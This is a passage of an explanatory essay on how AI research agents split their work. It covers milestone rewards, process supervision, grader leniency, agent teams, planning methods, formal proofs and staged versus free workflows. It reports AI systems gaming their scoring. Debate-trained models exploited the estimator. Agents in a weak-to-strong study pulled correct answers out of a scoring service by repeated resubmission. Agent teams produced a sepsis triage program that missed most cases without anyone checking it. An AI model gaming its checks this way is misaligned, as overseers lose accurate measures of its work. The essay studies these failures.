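In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. Extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best if each one equals the change in some measure of progress, and that measure returns to zero at the end. In the example, the assistant would earn 0.2 at each milestone and lose the accumulated bonuses when the run finished. The bonuses would help it learn sooner, but its total reward would depend only on the explanation. This method requires a trustworthy final score *g(y)*, which open-ended research doesn't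 have, so the milestones may be the only reward available.

Most of the evidence on rewarding steps comes from mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on reasoning steps (process supervision) and training on final answers alone (outcome supervision) led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school word problems. Training on final answers alone, however, left more faulty reasoning behind the right answers. A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human judgments of single steps to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When it picked the best of many attempts at competition problems, 78% of its choices were right, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers.

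Human judgments are expensive, so later researchers had a model continue from each step many times and scored the step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. This avoids the expense but needs a known answer, so it is a form of outcome supervision applied to steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that process reward models had not worked well in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely with outcome rewards. The company had trouble defining a step and judging whether an intermediate step was right, and a model trained against a process reward model learned to exploit it. All three problems seem likely to be worse in research than in mathematics.

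Wu and colleagues' book summaries are a closer example of milestone rewards, since the model was rewarded separately for each summary and no reward passed between levels. A summary of chapter two that kept the muddy boots would have earned nothing extra if that detail later improved the summary of the whole book. A developer could share some of the later reward with earlier summaries, but would then need to work out which of them deserved it.

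A more recent attempt to reward the parts of an argument went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to hold prover-estimator debates about reading-comprehension questions. They scored the estimator on every part with the Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the estimator's probability that the part is true, and *y* is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The prover earned rewards for finding parts where the estimates were wrong and for reaching correct answers. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or made the debate uninformative, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

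Guan and Hou think the cause is a mismatch between the theory's ideal players and what this kind of training produces, and that a larger model would not be enough to fix it. But they trained only a small model, with about a billion parameters, and it might have been too weak to split up arguments about long texts. The measurements had a problem even before training, because a few debates appeared to have a perfect Brier score of zero when the estimator had given no valid probability to score.

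### What a passed milestone can miss

The zeros in *AutoResearchClaw* passed a check for a different reason. The run with the eight identical results was meant to find which of eight kinds of cross-validation works best when data are scarce. In cross-validation, a researcher repeatedly sets aside part of the data, trains a model on the rest and tests it on the part set aside, to estimate how well the model will do on new data. The estimate can be biased, meaning too high or too low on average. In the unaided run, all eight methods had a bias of exactly zero.

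If this were true, every method would be perfect. It is far more likely that the experiment didn't really compare them. The number check couldn't detect this problem because the zeros did come from the experiment. The code had also run without crashing, and the run had produced a complete manuscript, but none of this showed which method was best.

A better milestone for this stage would be an experiment that can detect real differences between the methods. One could test this on artificial data where at least one method is known to be biased. Before any experiment starts, *AutoResearchClaw* checks for versions of the code that are identical when they should differ, but different code can still produce the same meaningless output.

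An automatic grader can also pass work that fails the standard it is supposed to apply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found an example while developing tests of AI models as scientific assistants. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a test in which a model had to explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants through pollen. Biologists wrote a marking scheme from 0 to 10, and a language model applied it.

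To earn a given score, a plan had to meet all the requirements for the lower scores, and the grader stopped at the first requirement the plan failed. Plans that scored 5 or more counted as "feasible", and 86% of the plans from the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so. When human experts reviewed a small random sample of the feasible plans, they marked down more than 70% of them.

One common reason was the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The marking scheme required each plan to name the vector it used, but many plans described a generic one. The automatic grader tended to accept this, while the experts followed the scheme and did not. Taking the median of ten grader runs per plan had not solved the problem, because a grader that is lenient about a requirement is usually lenient every time.

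These models are two years old, the sample was at most five plans for each task, and Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many of the marked-down plans fell below 5. They also ask whether naming the vector matters. If it doesn't, the mistake was in the scheme and the grader's verdict may have been reasonable. Still, if the sample was typical, a developer who used this grader to reward a model would mostly have rewarded plans that experts scored lower.

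The researchers also found that a strict series of gates hides differences in quality. Two plans might both score 2 out of 10 because they lack the same component, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. So they added a second score that gives points for each requirement separately. A developer can learn more about a weak plan from this score, but a plan can earn many points and still be certain to fail in the laboratory. Training on the second score would therefore have the same weakness as the milestone bonuses in the table above.

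### Who checks the whole?

Dividing the work can also lead to less checking. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why.

In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which brought the average to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents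 had to decide how to balance the two goals.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the team version, a manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a separate coding agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most five points with two weaker models.

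Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run, and found that the teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. An agent told to write one module tended to treat everything else as another agent's job. That is sensible for an agent that should follow its instructions, but it meant that no agent took responsibility for the overall result.

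The researchers then tried several remedies. In some teams, each module had to pass a review before it counted as finished, a gate like those in staged research assistants. The reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager, and some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, worked much better. A written safety specification also helped, and combining the two worked best.

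The next table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that advantage remains after accounting for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team | Advantage left after accounting for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
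| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly because someone checked the whole program again. The specification raised the score without more checking, probably because it made the agents more cautious in their own modules. A research team could therefore improve its score by adding a specification, even if nobody tests the result.

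These estimates are less certain than they look. The model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller, and differences in checking explained them consistently for only one of the five models. All the models were versions of Claude. Because the two goals conflicted, a low safety score partly reflects a different choice about how to balance them rather than a mistake.

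The sepsis teams divided the work into modules rather than stages, but an agent that sees only a research assistant's analysis stage has just as little reason to question the experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that one agent should test the final conclusion against the original question and be able to change the work of any stage. In the cross-validation project, that agent would have had to ask which of the eight methods was best, and it could not have answered from the zeros.

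## How do other AI agents divide their tasks?

A staged research assistant divides its work into stages that its developer chose before anyone asked it a question. Most other agents divide a task after reading it, and some wait until they have tried it. The manager agent in the sepsis experiment, for example, read its assignment before dividing the work into modules.

### Five methods on one small task

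Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train to Edinburgh and a hotel room for a conference on Tuesday morning, for at most £300 in total. A Monday train costs £220 and a night in the hotel costs £100, which is £20 too much. A Sunday train costs £80, so going a day early and staying two nights comes to £280. The agent doesn't know any of these prices at the start.

Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting in 2022. The model lists the simpler questions that make up a hard one, then answers them in order, reading its earlier answers each time. Here the questions might be what the train costs, what the hotel costs, and whether the total is within £300. The model would correctly conclude that £320 is too much, then stop because its list has no question about Sunday. The method suits puzzles that contain all the necessary information from the start.

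Plan-then-execute agents apply the same idea to actions. A model writes a list of steps, and the same model or another one carries them out with tools. For example, an agent with £300 that plans to book Monday's train and then a room could spend £220 on the train before discovering that the remaining £80 won't pay for the room.

ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues also introduced in 2022, works without a list. The model writes a short thought, takes one action, reads the result and then writes another thought. It could look up Monday's train and the hotel, find that the total price is too high, and try Sunday before booking anything. But the division exists only in these thoughts, so the model may lose track and look up Monday's train again.

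ADaPT, which Archiki Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a task only when an agent reports that it failed. For example, an agent asked to book a trip within a budget first tries to do the whole job. If it reports that it couldn't, a planning model splits the job into smaller ones, such as finding the cheapest pair of dates and then making the bookings. If the agent reports failing at one of these, the model splits that one too, up to a set limit. If the agent overspends but reports success, ADaPT doesn't split the task.

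In the last method, a lead agent delegates to workers. One worker looks for trains while another looks for hotels, and both return their best offers for Monday. The lead agent adds up the prices, finds that the trip would cost too much, and asks both workers to search again for Sunday. Neither worker could have noticed the problem, because each saw only one of the prices.

| Method | Who decides the split | When | Can it change? |
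|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed staging | The developer | Before the request arrives | No |
| Least-to-most | The model | Before the first answer | No |
| Plan-then-execute | The model or a separate planner | Before the first action | Not in the basic version |
| ReAct | The model | At every step | Yes, at every step |
| ADaPT | A planning model | After an attempt fails | Yes, by splitting the part that failed |
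| Lead agent | The lead agent | At the start and after each round | Yes, between rounds |

Fixed staging is the only approach in which the person or model choosing the division has not seen the request. But the developer can test one division on many past requests and improve it, while a model that makes a new plan each time may make a bad one.

### Fixed plans and changing plans on the web

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) tested planning on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Agents without a planning step first attempted each of 381 tasks five times with each of five models. They solved 14 tasks in all 25 attempts and failed 158 tasks every time.

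The researchers then gave agents plans for those 158 hard tasks. In most of the tests, a model wrote a plan from the request and a picture of the first page. The same model or another one carried out the plan in at most 30 actions, without revising it. The plans came in four formats: a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, a short narrative and pseudocode (a rough imitation of a computer program).

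With plans, agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with all of these successes, which is too generous because the agents also got many more attempts. Each task had 25 original attempts, then up to 195 more from 39 combinations of models and planning methods, each tried five times. An agent that would solve a task 2% of the time without a plan has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row, but a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 195 attempts. The best single combination solved only about 17 of the 158 tasks.

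Many of the successes were repeatable, though, so luck doesn't explain them all. The combinations averaged success rates between 30% and 85% on the tasks they solved at least once in five attempts. If they had solved each of those tasks only once, the average would have been 20%.

The study also used three models to compare fixed plans with plans that the agent rewrote at every step. This table covers plans written as numbered lists, where the same model wrote the plan and carried it out.

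| Model | Hard tasks solved at least once, fixed plan | Same, changing plan | Success rate on those tasks, fixed plan | Same, changing plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 4 | 8 | 85% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | 53% | 39% |

Zambrano and colleagues read the records and found that agents with changing plans often repeated actions in a loop, lost track of their progress, or marked subtasks as complete too early, which fits their lower consistency. But these agents also solved more tasks with two of the models and succeeded slightly more often overall. For Gemini, 3.7% of all attempts succeeded with a changing plan and 3.0% with a fixed one.

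The format of a fixed plan made a bigger difference. Gemini succeeded in 5.5% of attempts when its fixed plan was written as a narrative. With each of the three models, the best fixed format beat the changing plan, but this comparison somewhat favours fixed plans because it uses the best of four formats, while the changing plans were written only as numbered lists.

The comparison also mixes the effect of a changing plan with the effect of a heavier workload, because agents with changing plans had to plan and choose actions at the same time, while agents with fixed plans only had to choose actions. The agents with changing plans rewrote them at every step, which is an extreme form of flexibility. An agent that changed its written plan only when something went wrong might avoid both the loops and the outdated plans, but the study didn't test one. The models are also old and weak by current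 standards.

### Procedures written in advance

A developer who knows a type of task well can write better instructions than a model planning from one request. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith tested this on four types of task in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025). Their procedures split each task into a fixed sequence of subtasks, and split some of those again. The agent could start the next subtask only after a model confirmed that the current one was complete.

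One type was travel booking, with 43 requests for an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel. Without a procedure, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b didn't choose the right outbound flight for any request. With one, it chose the right outbound flight for 81% of requests, both flights for 60%, and both flights and the hotel for 40%. In the hardest version of a block-stacking puzzle, the same model succeeded about 70% of the time with a procedure and less than 5% without. A model a sixth of its size also did better with the procedure than the larger model did without one.

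The unaided results were so low partly because the larger model tended to go back and forth between reading the request and reading the rules, without taking notes, until it reached the limit of 100 steps. For some tasks, Hsiao and colleagues could reduce this looping just by adding "have notes on the request" to the goal. A procedure that told the model to take notes thus fixed a problem that had little to do with dividing the task, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this.

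Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write procedures for the block puzzle and a game about moving units on a map. These procedures helped too, but less reliably than the human-written ones, which tended to be more specific.

A procedure for booking flights is fairly easy to write because every trip has the same parts. The developer of a research assistant would have to write one for questions whose parts nobody knows yet, but could still include steps that apply to most research, such as taking notes on what to measure and testing the measurement on a case with a known answer.

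### When several agents help

Whether it pays to hand parts of a task to other agents depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A lead agent gives work to the others and combines what they return.
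- Agents without a leader discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- A mixed team has a lead agent, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total step limit, so a team couldn't do better just by taking more steps. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
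| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | +2% with independent agents, −19% with a lead agent |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, a lead agent and its workers raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent searched sources one at a time and ran out of steps before covering enough of them. Workers could search different sources at the same time without needing each other's results.

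In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Assigning the first two jobs separately was pointless, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its limited steps on messages about those two jobs.

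Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each arrangement amplified errors. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, because every mistake went straight into the combined answer. It was 4.4 for teams with a lead agent that could reject a bad result before using it. Agents in a leaderless team can correct each other, but no agent has to approve a result before the others build on it. The study found that teams without central checking generally let more errors through.

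These factors measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused, which the researchers estimated from records of the runs. A factor of 17 therefore doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Having a lead agent doesn't guarantee good results. In Minecraft, teams with a lead agent failed 72% of the time, compared with 43% for a single agent.

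Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds for newer models, which solve more tasks alone, teams will be useful for fewer tasks. But the single agent did well in Minecraft and poorly in financial analysis, and with only six sets of tasks, it is hard to tell whether teams did worse because a task was easy or because its steps had to happen in order. The software and command-line results are also uncertain, since each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

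### Lemmas as milestones

The largest projects that agents have divided successfully are in formal mathematics, where people or AI systems write proofs in a language such as Lean and a computer checks every step. Mathematicians were already dividing this work before AI agents took it up. *The Equational Theories Project* (Tao, 2025) describes a standard method in which a readable "blueprint" breaks a difficult theorem into small intermediate results called lemmas.

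*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets many agents share the work of proving theorems in Lean. The platform stores each lemma's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can prove a theorem using lemmas that nobody has proved yet. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from those lemmas, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once other agents have proved them all.

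Their main example is a theorem about cubes in any number of dimensions, *n*. If you pick more than half of a cube's corners, at least one of them is directly connected to √*n* or more of the others you picked. On an ordinary cube, √3 is about 1.7, so any five of the eight corners include one that is connected to at least two of the other four. The proof uses a table of numbers that records which corners are connected, with some of the entries made negative, and the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that one can calculate from it. It combines three lemmas:

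1. Half of the eigenvalues of the full table are √*n*, and the other half are −√*n*.
2. Removing some rows and the matching columns can lower the largest eigenvalue only within certain limits. If you remove the corners you didn't pick, which are fewer than half, it is still at least √*n*.
3. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller table can't exceed the largest number of connections that any picked corner has to the others.

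The largest number of connections is therefore at least √*n*. An agent can prove the third lemma without knowing about the other two lemmas or about cubes.

Each lemma is a milestone, and Lean is the gate that checks its proof. Lean rejects every incorrect proof and accepts correct ones, so it avoids the missed errors and false alarms of the checks in ordinary research assistants. The handoff is also complete because the next agent needs only the lemma's statement, not the reasoning behind it. Agents can also prove that a lemma is false. In the cube project, one agent disproved a lemma that another had relied on, and the second agent corrected it by adding the missing condition.

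Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements matched the original mathematics. On their platform, a person therefore has to approve the final goal, the definitions and the main milestones. An agent that hasn't seen the source translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics so the person can compare it with the source. The smaller lemmas don't need approval, because even if one is oddly worded, the proof is sound as long as the approved goal still follows from it.

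### Who divided the two great proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Prove2Me to write a complete Lean version in 11 days. It contains 29,511 theorems.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities. The agents wrote the lemmas, checked each other's statements and proved them. But they didn't have to work out the main division of the work, because they followed Wiles and Richard Taylor's argument as set out in a long survey by Taylor, Henri Darmon and Fred Diamond.

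The agents revised the finer divisions as they worked. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on a major theorem estimated to take months. On the ninth, the agents found that a statement was false, corrected it, and proved the whole branch that depended on it in less than three hours. They usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, but the first check didn't always catch a false one. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another caught it by calculating an example.

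Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that after some early progress, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, where a shared graph showed which statements still needed proofs. The platform also made Lean faster and helped agents find existing results, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, the agents had the same trouble with changing plans as the web agents, and they overcame it with a written record they could keep updating.

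Dividing the proof so finely also caused a lot of repetition. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Because the platform had checked each proof only against the statements of the lemmas it used, the team still had to check that the parts fitted together. It recompiled all the theorems the next morning and built the whole proof as a single project the day after.

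The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a version of the proof in Lean that is 43.1 million lines long.

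It is less clear who divided this proof into tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start, along with a list of 108 milestones. A Chinese article in Huxiu, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), credits Axiom's AI system with splitting the proof into those 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Both accounts could be true if the system drafted the blueprint. Either way, much of the division came from the literature, where mathematicians had already stated and proved thousands of intermediate results.

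Even so, Axiom lists 34 notable places where the agents' Lean proof had to depart from the published proof. The most serious involved a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. Getting past it required a different argument and led to a new result in group theory. If the scaffold had allowed only the published steps in their published order, the project would have got stuck there.

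### What research has in common with these tasks

The two proofs were easy to divide because the goal was known, a computer could check the parts, and agents could work on them separately. The agents started with the exact statement they needed to prove. But someone who asks why a network forgets doesn't know what the answer will look like, so she can't work backwards from it to a list of lemmas.

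Crafting in Minecraft has a known goal and steps that are easy to check, yet every kind of team did worse than a single agent because each step depended on the one before. The travel bookings show that dependent steps are less of a problem for one agent working through them in order. Separate parts are therefore mainly a reason to use several agents, while checkable parts are a reason to have stages and gates at all.

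Some research tasks do have all three features. Agents can search different databases, repeat an experiment with different random seeds, or check a list of citations without waiting for each other. But the difficult decisions, such as which explanation to test next, usually depend on everything the project has found so far.

| Task | Known goal | Checkable parts | Independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
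| Formal proof of a known theorem | Yes, in one exact statement | Yes, Lean checks every lemma | Yes, once the statements are written |
| Financial analysis | Yes, a specific question | Partly, by comparing figures with their sources | Mostly, workers can search different sources |
| Booking a trip | Yes, dates and a budget | Yes, by looking at prices and bookings | Partly, the dates and budget connect them |
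| Tasks on websites | Yes, a requested result | Partly, the page often shows whether an action worked | Few, most actions depend on the previous page |
| Crafting in Minecraft | Yes, a named object | Yes, the inventory shows each result | No, each step needs the one before |
| Open-ended research | No, the question itself may change | Partly, code and citations but not the value of an idea | Some, such as searches and repeated runs |

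## Do fixed stages beat steps the agent chooses itself?

An agent that chooses its own steps can base each decision on everything it has found so far, but it may still choose badly. A clean test would run an assistant twice on the same open-ended questions, with the same model, tools, checks and budget, once in stages fixed by its developer and once in steps it chose itself. Researchers have come close to this test a few times, but usually something besides the stages also changed.

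### Nine agents without a workflow

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 research agents at Anthropic. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of scalable oversight, with the weak teacher in place of the human supervisor. In the main task, the strong model had to learn from a teacher about an eighth its size which of two chatbot replies is better.

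The team measured success by the performance gap recovered:

*PGR = (m − w) / (c − w)*

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *m* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the agents' method, which cannot use those answers. If *w* is 60%, *c* is 80% and *m* is 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap between *w* and *c*.

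Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents could propose an idea, run an experiment, analyse data or train a model at any point, and they shared findings and code with each other. While building the system, the researchers had also tried a fixed workflow in which the agents proposed ideas, wrote a plan, wrote the code, checked that it ran, trained the model in full, analysed the results and started again. The agents did worse with this workflow than without it.

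Wen and colleagues think the workflow made the agents rush. Suppose an idea works only if the strong model gives the same verdict when the two replies swap places. An agent could check this on a few hundred pairs in minutes and drop the idea if the verdicts change. The workflow sent agents straight from the plan to the code and then to a full training run, which could take almost two hours, without first testing the premise. Agents without a workflow tended to run the quick check first.

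This is the most direct evidence against fixed staging in research, but it comes from development logs. The researchers saw the pattern in many runs, but they give no scores for it and didn't repeat the comparison at full scale. The workflow also had an obvious gap, since it checked whether the code ran but never whether the idea's premise was true. A developer who noticed the rushing could have added a stage for a quick test of the premise, and nobody knows how the agents would have done with it.

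The problem also suited agents that choose their own steps, because they could request a score at any time. An agent pursuing a useless idea soon sees that its score has stopped rising. There is no such score for a research question like why a network forgets.

### Directions helped and ready-made ideas didn't

It did help when the researchers gave each of a team's nine members a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. That team improved faster and finished with a higher score than a team whose members started without one.

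Without directions, the agents crowded into a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues tracked the crowding by having Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If seven of them move to self-training and the other two stay where they are, it falls to 0.99. In the experiment, the undirected team's entropy dropped quickly and the directed team's did not. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may account for some of the difference in their scores.

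More detailed instructions made progress much worse. In development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. Many of the ideas resembled each other, and others sounded good but failed in practice. Because the agents had to carry out these ideas, they used computing time on work they would otherwise have dropped at the first bad result.

An earlier experiment with a much weaker model also found no consistent benefit from ready-made ideas. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave a GPT-4o research agent seven problems from machine-learning competitions. Working from its own ideas, the agent closed on average 5.4% of the gap between the organisers' baseline and the best human entry. It closed 3.5% with ideas from leading papers and competitors, and 7.1% with ideas from another AI system. The effect of the human ideas varied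 widely between problems. On rainfall prediction, the human idea lowered the agent's score from 47.5% to 12.3%, while on removing unwanted data from a trained model it raised the score from −18.0% to 6.8%. GPT-4o may have been bad at carrying out other people's ideas, and current models are far better programmers.

A staged assistant usually has a stage that settles on an idea and later stages that carry it out. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the first of these should choose a research direction but leave the method open. An agent told to look into "how the strong model's confidence relates to the teacher's mistakes" can drop a bad idea and stay within its assigned direction, which it couldn't do if told to build one particular method.

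### A score the agents could game

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. This let them choose methods partly by their scores on the test itself. However, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems after the researchers adjusted its settings. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

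The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they hadn't drawn out the model's preferences well enough for the method to use them, and that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

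Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it didn't need to learn from the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing their prediction for a single example, resubmitting everything, and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when some were blocked, the agents found others.

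A fixed workflow would probably not have prevented this. Each of these tricks could occur within an ordinary experiment stage and would have passed a gate that required a high PGR. The researchers addressed the problem by testing the methods on data that the agents had never been able to query, a check that works however the agents organise their work.

### Sprints that a newer model didn't need

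An article by an Anthropic engineer describes a scaffold for building whole applications, first with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with Opus 4.6. The early version had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the application in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would, and failed the sprint if any score fell below a threshold.

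Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, so each sprint had a milestone and a gate. The developer had fixed this routine, but the agents wrote the milestones themselves after reading the request.

The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. The planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. A single agent without the scaffold produced a program in which the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. In the three-agent version, the engineer could play the game, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. That version also cost more than 20 times as much and had a planner and an evaluator, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the sprints.

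With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints. The new version received a one-line request for a browser-based music production program, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but it checked the program only after the generator finished building. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round that the record button didn't record anything.

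This is weak evidence about sprints. The article describes one finished program from each version of the scaffold, and the two programs are different. It doesn't report what Opus 4.6 would have built with sprints, or how well it would have built the game maker without them. The engineer also judged the results personally. The article does show that Opus 4.6 could complete a large program without sprints, which the engineer had thought Opus 4.5 needed, but Opus 4.6 might have built a better one with them.

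Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a second example of an aid that became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so the company's developers had the scaffold clear the context and start a new agent from a handoff note. Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, so the resets were no longer useful.

In the coding scaffold, the engineer told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The specification set out what the agents had to deliver, and the agents worked out how to produce it. A research assistant using any model could have similar milestones without a fixed sequence of steps between them.

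### Holding agents to a direction

Judging a program is easier than judging an explanation, so the coding results may not carry over to open-ended research. Du and Chung tested agents on such research in October 2026, using an environment called Station. Six agents each choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for the others to read. Three of them run Gemini 3.1 Pro, two run Claude Opus 4.8 and one runs GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks, and every agent takes one turn per tick.

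Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from dropping hard questions for easier ones:

- One agent becomes the Supervisor. The others must send it a proposal that describes their direction, explains why a human researcher would care about it, and promises to stay with it for at least 60 ticks. If an agent wants to switch early, the Supervisor refuses unless the work is truly impossible, for example because an essential piece of software is missing. It may not suggest directions of its own.
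- Every 50 ticks, each agent has to stop and review its own work. For this review, GPT-5.5 temporarily replaces the agent's usual model and plays an outside expert. It might ask whether the agent is jumping between directions, overstating its results or polishing something trivial.

Neither mechanism sets an order of work. An agent bound to a direction can still read, experiment and revise its hypothesis at any time. The agent answers one of the review questions with a 60-tick plan that includes goals, milestones and a rough timetable, but that plan is specific to its own project and comes after work has begun.

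To measure success without a score, Du and Chung gave agents the main questions from three recent conference papers and withheld the answers. They split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. The papers asked whether a game-playing network makes internal plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure, and how a network that reads its input step by step remembers when things happened. A GPT-5.5 agent graded the results. For the first paper, its majority verdict matched that of one of the paper's authors on 64 of 66 judgments.

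| Task | Station, 300 ticks | Station, first 100 ticks | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal plans | 75.8% | 72.4% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden structure | 70.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory for time | 41.9% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

AI Scientist-v2, which has four fixed stages, did far worse than Station despite having at least as much time for experiments. The fixed stages may not be the reason, since Codex Multiagent-v2 had a looser structure and did no better. Du and Chung told its agents to repeat a cycle of choosing questions, running tests and challenging the results, while a root agent decided what to investigate in each round and reassigned the others as results came in. Judging from the records, both systems seem to have chosen unsuitable things to look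 for early in the first task, which spoiled their later analyses, even though Codex was free to change course.

Unlike both rivals, Station also has models from three companies, several independent lines of research and a shared library of papers. Du and Chung say they can't attribute its lead to any one of these. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the three papers in training, although this would have helped the other systems too.

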